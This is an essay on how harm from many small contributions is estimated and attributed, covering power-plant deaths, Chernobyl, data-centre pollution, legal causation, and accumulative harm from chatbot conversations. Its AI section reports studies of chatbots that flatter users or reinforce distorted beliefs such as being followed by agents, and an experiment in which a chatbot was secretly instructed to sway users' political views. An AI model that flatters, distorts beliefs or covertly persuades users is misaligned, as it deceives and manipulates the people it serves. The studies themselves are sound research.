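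In another of Nefsky's cases, 1,000 torturers hurt a single victim, and each gets a back massage for taking part. The expected harm from each torturer is only a fifth of a barely perceptible difference in pain, so the massage seems to outweigh it. In an earlier post, *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), Chappell answers that even a tiny increase in pain is serious if it lasts for decades. If the pain is brief and the massages together do more good than the torture does harm, the case instead raises the question of how to compare harms and benefits to different people.

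Chappell's reply is more convincing for fish than for pain, because there may be no precise fact about how much something hurts beyond what the victim can feel. An analyst of emissions doesn't have to settle that question, because death isn't a matter of degree in the way pain is. If smoke from all ten plants kills a resident who would otherwise have survived the year, then some amount between none and all of it is enough to kill them. That amount will vary with age and health, so in a population of 2 million, even one plant's smoke is likely to raise a few people's exposure to a fatal level.

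### Buffers

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, argues that Kagan's reasoning fails even if every case has a threshold, because the chance of crossing it can be far lower than 1/T. In his example, a man prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sells more than 18,000, he will print 25,000 the next month.

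One purchase could therefore trigger 5,000 extra shirts, and a 1 in 5,000 chance of doing so would amount to one expected shirt. But a customer who knows the sales history can see that the chance of sales reaching exactly 18,001 is far smaller. The distance between the current total and the threshold acts as a buffer. Budolfson thinks the meat trade has buffers at every stage, because wholesalers and shops regularly have meat left over. He similarly thinks that a household that turns off its lights has almost no chance of changing how much electricity power stations generate.

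Chappell replies that people can rely on a buffer only if they can predict the total. When campaigners are urging everyone to eat less meat, someone thinking of giving it up can't be sure how many others will do the same, so production may be closer to a threshold than it looks.

Budolfson is right that nobody can get the chance of 1/T from arithmetic alone, and Kagan had already made an exception for people with special information. They disagree about how common such information is, which varies by case. Suppose several factories discharge waste into a lake that can safely absorb a known amount. If the total is steady and far below that amount, one more small discharge does no harm. If the total is just below it, one more discharge could cause all the damage, and its expected harm is well above the average. An operator who relies on a buffer therefore needs to show how large it is.

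The chance that a single contribution causes harm can be difficult to estimate, as it is for climate change. Budolfson argues that if one car trip takes emissions past a threshold, other people's emissions would have done so an instant later anyway. Nefsky considers the reply that even a tiny delay could alter a storm, because the atmosphere is chaotic. She answers that the delay is as likely to make the storm milder as worse. She allows that a trip would matter if global emissions happened to peak just as they crossed a threshold, so an extremely small chance of harm remains.

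She then asks what that chance would imply for two drivers. Ms Lavish drives her SUV for fun most Sundays, and Ms Green, who lives frugally, occasionally drives to the woods to hike. If the chance is too small to count against Ms Lavish's trip, expected harm gives her no reason to stay at home. If it is large enough, it also counts against Ms Green's trip, provided the two trips produce the same emissions and give the drivers the same benefit. Treating the two trips alike is a problem for a theory of what each person owes, but less of one for a safety analysis, where two plants with the same emissions and surroundings ought to get the same estimate.

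### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky's own solution is to hold that an act can help to bring about an outcome even if the same thing would have happened without it. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, gives the example of someone who votes for Hillary Clinton. The voter may think of her vote as real progress towards electing Clinton without believing that it will decide the result, and Nefsky thinks there is something importantly right in this.

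As Kahn sets out the conditions, people have a reason to avoid an act if it could be part of what causes a bad outcome and the outcome is still "up in the air", meaning that it might not happen, partly because too few people act that way. On this account, an operator could have a reason to cut emissions even if no single plant made a difference, provided the harm was still avoidable.

Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, explains why she doesn't simply appeal to taking part in a group. Suppose someone asks why he should pour his pint of water into a cart for thirsty men if it won't help them. Telling him that he would be doing his part doesn't answer the question, because a useless act doesn't seem to be part of the rescue. If pouring counts as taking part because it expresses solidarity, he could hold up a supportive banner instead and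 keep his water.

James Fanciullo, in *What is the point of helping?*, argues that Nefsky's account of helping gives problematic results in some cases, and that if people do have a reason to act when they seem unable to make a difference, it can't be the one she identifies. Hindriks, in *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, holds that people have a duty to contribute only if they can raise the probability of the outcome by an appropriate amount. That condition would suit a safety analyst, who needs a number. Nefsky's account may show that an operator has a reason to emit less, but the analyst can't use it to work out how many deaths to record for the plant.

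### Shrader-Frechette's case for counting risk

The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette proposed a way to get such numbers long before this debate, in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (1987). The paper begins with the gas leak at Bhopal and the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station. Besides the people who died or fell ill, many others supposedly suffered slight, painless effects that they couldn't perceive. Shrader-Frechette agrees with Parfit that ignoring such effects would be wrong, but thinks his examples of the torturers and the thirsty men are a poor guide to them.

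Parfit's examples stipulate what each act does, treat pain as the only harm, and divide acts into those that cause harm and those that don't. Outside such examples, exposure to a dangerous chemical may be painless, and its effect is to raise a person's risk of falling ill later. It is also hard to know which other acts belong with those that cause harm.

Shrader-Frechette argues that this uncertainty gives polluters an excuse, because they can deny that the other acts took place. She cites the American nuclear tests of 1951 to 1962, which exposed about 400,000 servicemen to fallout. Thousands of them or their survivors blamed the radiation for injuries and deaths. The government answered that the many other exposures needed to cause such harm hadn't occurred. She reports that courts had awarded benefits to only ten men.

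She proposes instead to treat an increase in risk as a harmful effect of a single act. Engineers at the time used a dose-response curve, which relates a dose to the harm it causes. On that curve, one rad, a unit of absorbed radiation, caused about 0.0002 cancers. At that rate, an operator who gives one rad each to 5,000 people causes one expected cancer, and nobody has to identify the other members of a group. She thinks the approach also works for thresholds, since an act that moves someone closer to a threshold makes them more likely to cross it.

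The criticism is partly unfair to Parfit, who had discussed small chances in the same chapter and set the radiation case aside because he thought it was easy. It is stronger against his appeal to sets of acts, which he gave up the following year. Her alternative is also open to question, because someone whose risk went up but who never falls ill may not have been harmed. An analyst can avoid that question by counting expected deaths instead of people at higher risk. In practice, analysts also need evidence about low doses, where effects are hardest to detect.

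### Sorting real cases

Whether an operator's defence has any force depends on how the contributions combine. Kahn, a political theorist at Durham University, uses the term "essentially aggregative harm" for a bad outcome of many uncoordinated acts that is worse than the sum of the wrongful harm attributable to each act alone. She divides such harm into three types.

| Type | How the acts combine | Kahn's real cases | What bears on a single contribution |
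|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Harm begins or gets worse when the total passes some level | Climate change, hunting a species to extinction | How far the total is from that level, and how predictable it is |
| Insignificant difference | Large changes in the total matter and small ones don't, with no exact level | Gentrification, microaggressions, systemic risk in financial markets | For Nefsky, whether the outcome is still avoidable (Kagan and Chappell deny that such cases exist) |
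| Compound | Different kinds of contribution cause harm only in combination | The vulnerability of working-class single mothers in American cities to homelessness | Whether the other ingredients are present, and whether someone else supplies the same one |

Some cases are hard to place. Kahn treats climate change as a threshold case, but notes that other writers have put it in each of the other two types. Gentrification might also involve thresholds. No single newcomer transforms a neighbourhood, but a family either can or can't afford the next rent increase, so one more newcomer could force a particular family out.

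Kahn illustrates the compound type with a lake. Twenty agents release one chemical into it, 30 release another, and 40 release a third. Each chemical is harmless by itself, but together they produce a gas that kills six people. If any one agent had held back, the six would still have died, so an analyst who studied each discharge separately would attribute no deaths to any of the 90 agents.

Kahn reads Parfit's 1984 account as requiring restraint only from the 20, the smallest group that could have prevented the deaths. She objects that this singles them out unfairly, and that the gas would still form if just one of them carried on. She prefers a duty of restraint along Nefsky's lines, which would cover all 90. She thinks that in the long run people should work to create or reform institutions that can prevent such harm, because a government can coordinate contributors better than they can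 coordinate themselves.

### A check for the analyst

An analyst can check whether the puzzle arises by comparing two estimates. To get the first, the analyst estimates how many deaths would be avoided if each contributor alone stopped, then adds up the results. The second is the number of deaths avoided if all of them stopped. The estimates are 0 and 6 for Kahn's lake, and 100 and 20 for the imaginary version of the plants in which every fifth one triggers 10 deaths. When the two estimates differ, studying one contributor at a time is misleading, and the analyst has to examine them all together.

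Dividing the total equally among the contributors doesn't solve the problem. Parfit imagines four people whose combined weight is enough to work a lift and save 100 trapped miners. If a fifth joins them, each person's equal share is 20 lives, even though the fifth saved nobody and could have gone elsewhere and saved ten other people.

For the ten plants as originally described, the two estimates agree if harm rises in proportion to exposure. Each plant then causes 2 deaths a year however many others are running. Closing one would reduce the toll from 20 to 18, and closing all ten would reduce it to zero. Dividing the deaths equally among the plants also gives the right figure, because the plants are identical. The operator's claim to make no difference is false, and the analyst can say so without deciding whether pain can get worse unnoticed or whether groups can do wrong.

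The operator could still argue that closing its plant would save no one, because the other nine would burn more fuel to replace the lost electricity. That may be true, but closing the plant may not be the only way to reduce emissions. If a filter would let the plant generate the same electricity with less smoke, the other plants would have no reason to burn more fuel, and the operator could prevent some of the deaths on its own.

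## Estimating harm that builds up slowly

The running example assumes that emissions cause 20 deaths a year. A real analyst has to estimate that number, usually by starting with how much pollution a plant releases, then working out how much this raises the concentration in the air, how many people breathe that air and for how long, and how much the exposure adds to their risk of dying.

### From a chimney to a death toll

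Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, followed these steps for the gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre. The site publishes no hourly emissions, so they estimated them from a list of the turbines, each model's emission rate and the share of the time it ran. The result was about 216 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour. Michael Cork, a biostatistician who has made similar estimates for several American communities, says in Harvard Chan School's *Analyzing air pollution health, economic risks from AI data centers* that even this step can be surprisingly hard, because there are often no comprehensive records of how frequently a plant runs.

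Qiang and colleagues used satellite measurements to check the next step. From April to July 2026, nitrogen dioxide within 5 km of the turbines rose, relative to the surrounding area, by about half of its previous average. This increase was the most unusual among the 656 American urban locations they compared.

Most of the estimated deaths are much further away. Nitrogen oxides turn into fine particles over several hours as the wind carries them, so the researchers used an air quality model to estimate where the particles would end up. In that model, half of the deaths occurred more than about 150 km from the site, and the total was 4.4 deaths a year. A different air quality model gave 6.0, partly because in that model the gas left the turbines at ground level. The largest increase, to 8.5, came when the researchers kept the original model, with the same emissions, weather and population,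 but took the dose-response curve from a more recent study of American adults.

Dose-response curves for air pollution come from studies that follow large groups of people for years and compare death rates in cleaner and dirtier places, after adjusting for differences such as age and smoking. The studies report a relative risk (RR), which is the risk in the exposed group divided by the risk in a similar unexposed group. An RR of 1 means exposure has no effect, and an RR of 2 means it doubles the risk. In the region with the ten power plants, emissions raise the yearly risk of death from 1,000 to 1,001 in 100,000, so the RR is 1.001.

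The attributable fraction is the share of cases in an exposed population that would not have occurred without the exposure:

Attributable fraction = (RR − 1)/RR

The formula divides by RR because, of every RR deaths with the exposure, one would have happened anyway. With an RR of 2, half of the deaths are attributable to the exposure. With an RR of 1.001, the fraction is 0.001/1.001, or just under one death in 1,000. Multiplying this fraction by the region's 20,020 deaths a year with the emissions gives 20 attributable deaths a year.

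Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, applies the same formula to each age group in each American county:

Deaths = population × death rate × (1 − 1/RR), where RR = e^(β × ΔC)

Here ΔC is the increase in the concentration of fine particles, β is the slope of the dose-response curve, and 1 − 1/RR is another way of writing the attributable fraction. COBRA, a screening tool from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), does this kind of calculation with a low and a high value of β. Han, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Health-Informed Computing*, give these as 0.00639 and 0.01133 for each microgram of particles per cubic metre of air.

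At the lower slope, the plants would produce an RR of 1.001 by adding only about 0.16 micrograms per cubic metre to the yearly average. The American air quality standard is 9 micrograms, so a region could easily comply with it and still have the 20 deaths. At the higher slope, the same 0.16 micrograms would cause about 35 deaths. An analyst who reports only one of these numbers hides the choice of slope, which matters more than most of the engineering.

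### Why nobody can just count the deaths

An extra 20 deaths in a year would be hard to detect by watching the death register instead of using a model. If 20,000 people are likely to die in a year, and each death is independent of the others, the actual number will vary by chance with a standard deviation of √20,000, or about 141, which is seven times the number of extra deaths.

Waiting longer helps, but slowly. Over n years, the extra deaths add up to 20n, while the standard deviation grows only to 141√n. Statisticians often ask for a difference of two standard deviations before they rule out chance, and the extra deaths reach that point when:

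20n = 2 × 141√n, which gives √n ≈ 14.1 and n ≈ 200

It would therefore take about 200 years for the deaths from the emissions to stand out. Even then, the analyst would have only an even chance of seeing the effect, because the true total is as likely to fall below its expected value as above it. The calculation assumes that the analyst knows exactly how many people would have died without the plants. If the analyst had to infer this from a neighbouring region of the same size, deaths in both regions would vary by chance and the wait would double to 400 years. Influenza, heatwaves and an ageing population would lengthen it further. For a single plant, which causes 2 deaths a year, the wait is 20,000 years even if the analyst knows exactly how many people would have died anyway.

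The time needed to detect an effect shrinks with the square of its size. If the ten plants emitted ten times as much and caused 200 deaths a year, two years of records would be enough. If all the smoke settled on a single village of 2,000 people, the increase would be obvious within a year. Epidemiologists therefore study heavily exposed groups, such as miners or the residents of very polluted cities, or pool data on millions of people. They measure the effect where it is large enough to detect and then estimate it at lower exposures.

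The death register would look normal whether the plants killed 20 people a year or none, so a normal register is no evidence that they are safe.

### Drawing the curve down to zero

The simplest assumption about low exposures is that harm stays proportional to dose, however small the dose. Radiation specialists call this the linear no-threshold assumption. If it holds, the expected number of deaths from a given total dose does not depend on how many people share it. Shrader-Frechette's figure of one cancer when 5,000 people each receive one rad would also mean one cancer when 5 million people each receive a thousandth of a rad. Specialists can then work with the collective dose, which is the average dose multiplied by the number of people.

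Harm may not rise in proportion to dose. There may be a threshold below which the body repairs all the damage, or the curve may be steeper at low doses than at high ones. Masley writes in *A crash course on US air pollution* that each extra microgram of fine particles does less harm where the air is already dirty. If that is right, a straight line fitted to data from very polluted cities would underestimate the deaths that a new power plant causes in a clean region.

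Researchers have so far found no safe level for fine particles, and Han and colleagues note that the EPA treats them as having no threshold. An analyst of the ten plants needs the slope of the curve at the concentration residents already breathe, rather than near zero, because traffic, farms and wood fires also produce particles. Suppose the air contains 8 micrograms per cubic metre before the plants add their 0.16. A threshold at 2 micrograms wouldn't change the estimate, while one at 10 would reduce it from 20 deaths to none. Large studies include many people who live at concentrations near 8 micrograms.

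The evidence is weaker for small doses of radiation. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice underlies radiation law in most countries, accepts the linear no-threshold assumption as a prudent basis for protecting people. But in its 2007 recommendations, it warned against calculating cancer deaths by multiplying trivial individual doses by very large populations. It intended collective dose, the sum of individual doses, for comparing options, such as finding which of two ways to organise a repair exposes workers to less radiation.

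This caution is statistically sound because random errors tend to cancel out in a large population, while an error in the slope applies to everyone. If the true risk at very low doses is zero, a calculation for 100 million people is wrong for all 100 million, even though the total looks precise.

Refusing to multiply small risks by large populations can also be a mistake, because it can leave out real deaths. If a one-in-a-million risk to each of 100 million people is real, it amounts to 100 expected deaths, as Parfit pointed out with his example of the nuclear engineers. The commission's warning doesn't show that the number of deaths is zero. An analyst can respect the warning by giving a range and stating how much of the total comes from doses too low for anyone to have measured their effects.

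### How many people Chernobyl killed

Estimates of deaths from the 1986 Chernobyl accident show how much can depend on these low doses. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, reported that investigators had directly attributed fewer than 50 deaths to the radiation. It expected an eventual total of up to 4,000 among the most exposed people. In 2006 the World Health Organization extended the forecast to other residents of contaminated areas. That year, the epidemiologist Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues made an estimate for all of Europe, and Ian Fairlie and David Sumner made one for the world in a report for a Green member of the European Parliament.

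| Estimate | People included | Eventual cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl Forum | About 600,000 emergency workers, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated areas | Up to 4,000 |
| World Health Organization | The same people and about 5 million others in contaminated parts of the three countries | Up to 9,000 |
| Cardis and colleagues | Everyone in Europe, up to 2065 | 16,000 (range 6,700 to 38,000) |
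| Fairlie and Sumner | Everyone in the world | 30,000 to 60,000 |

These estimates contradict each other less than they seem to, because much of the increase comes from including more people with smaller doses. Fairlie and Sumner started from a worldwide collective dose of about 600,000 person-sieverts (a sievert is a unit of radiation dose, adjusted for how harmful each type of radiation is). A 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert gives 30,000 deaths, and a 10% risk gives 60,000.

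The United Nations committee that reviews the effects of radiation decided in its 2008 report not to forecast deaths from low doses, because it considered the uncertainty unacceptable. Cancer registers won't resolve this uncertainty, because Cardis and colleagues expected several hundred million cancers in Europe from other causes over the same period, which would hide even their highest estimate.

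Like Bhopal, Chernobyl was an acute accident that also caused gradual harm. Nearly all the deaths in these forecasts are statistical deaths from small exposures. An analyst who excludes such deaths when assessing a power plant's routine emissions should also exclude them from a nuclear accident's death toll.

### What the data centres' electricity does

Han and colleagues made the best-known estimate of deaths from the air pollution that data centres cause in the United States. They first published it in December 2024 as "The Unpaid Toll", and later revised and renamed it. They count pollution from the power stations that supply the data centres and from the data centres' backup diesel generators, but not from the manufacture of chips and servers.

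For the power stations, the researchers divide the country into 14 electricity regions. If data centres use 5% of a region's electricity, they attribute 5% of its power stations' emissions to them. COBRA then estimates where the pollution goes and how many people it kills. For the generators, the researchers assume emissions are 10% of what the operators' permits allow.

The estimate for 2023 is 433 deaths, with a range of 320 to 546. Power stations account for 401 and generators for 32. For 2028, the estimate is 705 deaths if demand for computing grows slowly and 1,262 if it grows quickly. The original version estimated 1,300 deaths a year by 2030, the midpoint of a range from 940 to 1,590, according to UC Riverside (2024), where some of the researchers work.

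The first version assumed that the generators emit 10% of what their permits allow, and a permit may allow far less than a year of continuous running. In *Overestimating data center public health costs*, Mytton took the assumption to mean that the generators run for 10% of the year, or about 36 days. He concluded that this was 30 times too high, because operators test generators for an hour or two at a time, perhaps monthly, and rarely need them otherwise. Han and colleagues now cite records showing that actual emissions were about 7% of the permitted amount in Virginia in 2023, and between 3% and 12% at some data centres in Quincy, Washington. Their 10% looks somewhat high for an ordinary year, but not 30 times too high. Even if the generators never ran, the 2023 estimate would fall only from 433 to 401.

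Mytton's other complaint about the national figure was stronger. The first version relied on a consultancy's "medium" forecast of electricity demand without explaining why. The revised version instead uses a government laboratory's forecasts of 325 and 580 terawatt-hours in 2028. The difference between them accounts for most of the gap between 705 and 1,262 deaths.

Masley thinks the study is easy to misread as showing a large national problem. Outdoor air pollution kills about 83,000 Americans a year by the estimate Masley uses, and 433 deaths are about 0.5% of that. Han and colleagues also describe the national effect as modest, and put the cost at 1.3% of the health costs of all the fuel that American power stations, factories and buildings burn. These comparisons are useful for deciding which source of pollution to tackle first, but they don't make the 433 deaths any less likely to be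 real. The cost per household in the worst-affected county is also about seven times the national average.

Two newer studies use different methods. In *Air quality and health impacts of Data Center electricity demand*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated how the grid met the data centres' demand in 2023 and fed the emissions into a detailed model of atmospheric chemistry. They estimate 650 deaths, 513 from particles and 137 from ozone. Muller used records of about 2,800 data centres in 2025 and reports $24.6 billion in damage, of which $4.6 billion comes from local air pollution and the rest from greenhouse gases. Muller values each statistical death at about $10 million, so the air pollution damage corresponds to roughly 460 deaths.

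| Study | Year covered | Sources of pollution | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 2023 | Grid electricity and backup generators | 433 |
| Chen and colleagues | 2023 | Grid electricity | 650 |
| Muller | 2025 | Grid electricity | About 460 |

Part of the disagreement may be about the baseline. Han and colleagues give data centres an average share of each region's pollution. Chen and colleagues look at which power stations supply the additional demand, and in the Midwest these are often coal-fired units that pollute more than average. The second approach comes closer to estimating how much less pollution there would be without the data centres.

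Chen and colleagues estimate 469 to 557 deaths from particles, a range that looks too narrow. Han and colleagues' estimate for the same year's grid electricity is 401, below that range, and the choice of dose-response curve alone can change a result much more. When Muller used a steeper curve, the estimated total damage rose from $24.6 billion to $30.7 billion. The whole increase comes from air pollution, so the estimated deaths more than doubled, to over 1,000. Based on all three studies, a fair estimate is that American data centres' electricity causes several hundred deaths a year and possibly more than a thousand.

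Even that number includes harm from uses other than AI. Muller cites an estimate that AI accounts for about 15% of data centres' energy use, although that share is probably growing quickly.

### Judging a conversation or a year of conversations

Conversations with AI systems may also harm people gradually. This harm is much harder to estimate because researchers have no agreed unit of exposure, let alone a dose-response curve.

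Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that safety tests measure the wrong thing, since a typical test checks whether a chatbot's individual answers are acceptable. In their imagined example, a user repeatedly asks a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, so a reviewer who read it alone would approve it. But over many sessions the chatbot learns which explanations the user accepts and keeps confirming the same view.

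The term "trajectory neglect" has been used for the mistake of concluding that a system is safe for long-term use because no sampled answer was unacceptable. An operator makes a similar mistake by measuring one day's smoke, finding it harmless and checking no further.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with pollution is limited, because accumulation is more than a count of small failures. Unlike with smoke, the order of events can matter, since a request may be more persuasive once the user trusts the system, and a later answer can undo the effect of an earlier one. Repetition can also be good for people, as when someone learns a language with a chatbot, so assessors have to specify in advance which change in the user would count as harm.

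Their paper offers no measurements of its own, and the evidence it cites is mixed. In one experiment, three weeks with a flattering chatbot affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their dealings with other people. In another four-week experiment, the type of chatbot and conversation that researchers assigned had no significant effect on the outcomes they measured. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but this may be because unhappy people used it more.

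Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), at the AI company Anthropic and two other institutions, measured something closer to emissions. In *Who's in Charge?*, they analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe".

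The most common severe problem was the chatbot's potential to distort a user's view of reality, for instance by agreeing with their belief that government agents were following them. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, 76,000 of them would have this problem. Problems of at least moderate severity were much more common on some topics, reaching about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

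These rates describe what could happen to users. Signs that it actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting sending a message Claude wrote, were rarer. Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actual distorted actions in 0.018%. They consider these figures a lower bound, because someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

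The ratings could be too high or too low. The model's rating was within one level of a human's in more than 95% of test cases, but by that standard a "moderate" rating counts as agreeing with a "severe" one. For a category as rare as one in 1,300, even a few such errors could change the rate considerably.

User complaints wouldn't reveal the problem. In a separate set of conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received more approval than average. Like the residents near the power plants, the people affected may not notice anything wrong.

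Sharma and colleagues write that single instances may seem innocuous but that "repeated instances compound", and they compare this to people who lose themselves for decades in a relationship. This is plausible, but they studied single conversations, partly to protect privacy, so their data can't show whether the effects build up. The data also can't show whether 76,000 conversations would involve 76,000 people once each or a much smaller group every day, which matters a great deal if harm compounds.

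### Do small influences add up?

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this more directly. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who spent four weeks getting used to it. They then divided them at random into three groups for eight weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

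Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations.

The covert group read little about basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its members had seen the chatbot mention it, so the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. Even then, 40% never saw it mentioned. When it did come up, the relevant sentences typically totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Someone would therefore still have read less about basic income in three covert conversations than in one open conversation.

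Dose doesn't fully explain the small effect, though. Velez and colleagues estimated that the effect on people who received the covert arguments was still only 0.068 standard deviations. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew over the eight weeks. Participants in the top third for openings to persuade in their earlier conversations had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those in the bottom third, but their opinions didn't move any further.

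This is evidence against assuming that small influences add up. An analyst who assumed that each conversation had an effect of 21 points would predict a swing of 42 to 63 points from two or three conversations, but the actual swing was about 1 point. Passing remarks may work differently from a sustained argument, and if so, the effect of one can't be calculated by multiplying the effect of the other.

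The experiment doesn't rule out that such influences add up. If opinion had moved in proportion to the number of conversations, the gap between the top and bottom thirds would have been about 0.03 standard deviations, too small for this experiment to detect reliably. Eight weeks is also short compared with the years people may spend with a chatbot. And the comparison makes the open conversation's effect look relatively large, because the researchers measured it immediately afterwards, before it had time to fade.

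Fading may be the most important difference between persuasion and pollution. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues had a chatbot argue in favour of social media. Its effect was 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later, so about 60% remained. Suppose an influence fades steadily at that rate, which means that 84% of it survives each week. If the chatbot repeats the same influence every week, the total effect approaches a ceiling:

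Ceiling = weekly effect/(1 − 0.84) ≈ 6 × weekly effect

After a few months, each new week's effect only replaces what has faded. An analyst who added up ten years of weekly effects would get 520 times the weekly effect instead of 6 times. But the rate of fading comes from one experiment on one topic, and some influences may not fade at all, for instance if a user cuts off a friend on a chatbot's advice. An analyst therefore needs evidence of how long an influence on users lasts to claim that it accumulates.

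Adding across people is safer than adding across time. If a covert campaign moves 1% of voters in an electorate of 2 million, it moves 20,000 votes, whether or not the effect on each person grows. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that an effect of this size could matter in a close election. But their margin of error for the 1-point figure runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, or from 32,000 votes in the wrong direction to 74,000 in the intended one. The analyst would have to record that the true number may be zero.

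## Attributing a share of the harm to one system

Each of the ten plants adds 2 deaths a year to the region's total, but a family cannot determine from that figure whether the smoke killed their relative, or which plant it came from.

### Three questions about cause

When someone attributes an illness to an exposure, courts separate three questions: whether the exposure can cause the illness at all (general causation), whether it caused this person's illness (specific causation), and who supplied the exposure (source identification).

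Answering one of these questions may not help answer the others. A builder with mesothelioma almost certainly got it from asbestos, but if he worked for six firms, there may be no way to tell which firm's asbestos caused it. A chatbot company's logs may show exactly which product a teenager used, even though nobody knows whether the conversations did any harm.

Specific causation is often the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the exposure. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, points out that a single case therefore rarely offers an objective test. One exception is when investigators can match a bullet in a dead man's body to a particular gun. Smoke leaves no such evidence, so researchers compare groups of people and then must decide what the comparison implies for an individual.

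### Where the "but for" test breaks down

The usual legal test is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. It fails for Kahn's lake, because the six people would still have died if any one of the 90 agents had held back.

The "but for" test can also fail for the ten plants, even though harm there rises in proportion to exposure. Suppose each resident dies if the smoke reaching them exceeds a personal limit. Each year, 2 residents would die from one plant's smoke, 2 more would die from two plants' smoke but not one, and so on up to 2 who die only if all ten plants run, for a total of 20 deaths. Closing any one plant would save the same 2 people, those who die only if all ten run. All ten operators are "but for" causes of those 2 deaths, and none is a "but for" cause of the other 18.

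Each particle of smoke might instead have its own tiny chance of starting a fatal illness. Different plants would then kill different people, and each death would have one plant as its "but for" cause. The death toll would be the same under either account, so comparing death rates could not show which is right. An analyst can therefore say that each plant adds 2 deaths a year, but not that each has its own 2 victims.

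California's courts ask instead whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Under the state's standard jury instruction, such a factor must be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), an asbestos case, the state's Supreme Court held that a claimant doesn't have to show whose fibres produced the tumour, only that the defendant's product contributed substantially to the total dose, and so to the risk. That would help a family that couldn't tell the ten plants' smoke apart, but it would still have to show that smoke was the cause.

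### Why a doubled risk counts as proof

The probability of causation is the chance that an exposure caused one particular person's illness or death. Analysts usually assign each individual the attributable fraction for everyone exposed. For any one death in the region, that gives 20/20,020, or about 0.1%. The probability that a single plant caused the death is about 0.01%.

Civil courts generally require a claimant to show that causation is more likely than not. No family in the region could come close, although 20 people die each year. With RR for relative risk, the requirement is:

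(RR − 1)/RR > 1/2, which means RR > 2

This is why some courts and insurers treat a doubled risk as proof. According to *Methods to recognize work-related cancer in workplaces, the general population*, insurance schemes in some countries use a doubled risk to decide whether a cancer counts as an occupational disease. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2018) report in *Probability of causation for occupational cancer after exposure to ionizing radiation* that South Korea has calculated the probability of causation in claims for radiation-related cancer since 2005.

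The rule produces a sharp jump in liability. In the version of the example where all the smoke settles on one village, deaths there rise from 20 a year to 40. The relative risk is 2 and the probability is exactly 50%, so every family narrowly loses. If the smoke killed one more person, the probability would be 21/41, or 51%, and all 41 families could win. The operators would go from paying for none of the 20 deaths they caused to paying for all 41, including 20 they didn't cause. The rule also gives operators a reason to build a taller chimney, which spreads the same harm over more people and so lowers everyone's relative risk.

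Courts don't always require this calculation. In *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), which the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025) describes, a railway worker died of non-Hodgkin lymphoma after years of breathing diesel exhaust. An expert estimated that his exposure would cause between 2,864 and 3,875 extra cancers per million people, and concluded that exhaust was more likely than not a cause of the lymphoma. The trial judge excluded the opinion because no study linked exhaust to that disease. An appeals court reversed, holding that an expert may draw a reasoned inference from incomplete evidence.

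The extra risk alone doesn't raise the probability above 50%. About 2% of Americans, or 20,000 per million, develop this lymphoma at some point. Even if every extra cancer were a lymphoma, the attributable fraction would be at most 3,875/23,875, or 16%. The appeal court decided only that a jury could hear the expert, so the case supports a flexible approach to general causation more than it supports his conclusion about one man.

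### Greenland and Robins's objection

The epidemiologists Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, argue that the attributable fraction is not the probability of causation. It counts "excess" cases, which would not have occurred by the end of the study without the exposure. But an exposure can also bring forward an illness the person would have had anyway, perhaps a few years later. Greenland and Robins call every case in which the exposure played a causal role "etiologic", a category that includes all the excess cases and possibly many others.

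Suppose a group of soldiers is exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Over the next 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, 6 of them in the last five years. If radiation makes leukaemia arrive five years early in everyone who was going to get it, only the last 6 would have been free of it at the end of the 20 years without the test. The excess fraction is therefore 6/24, or 25%, but the probability of causation is 100% because radiation contributed to all 24 cases. If radiation instead causes mutations that lead to leukaemia in 6 soldiers and does nothing to the others, the excess fraction and the probability of causation are both 25%. Even a perfect comparison group couldn't distinguish between these accounts, because it would show 6 excess cases under either one.

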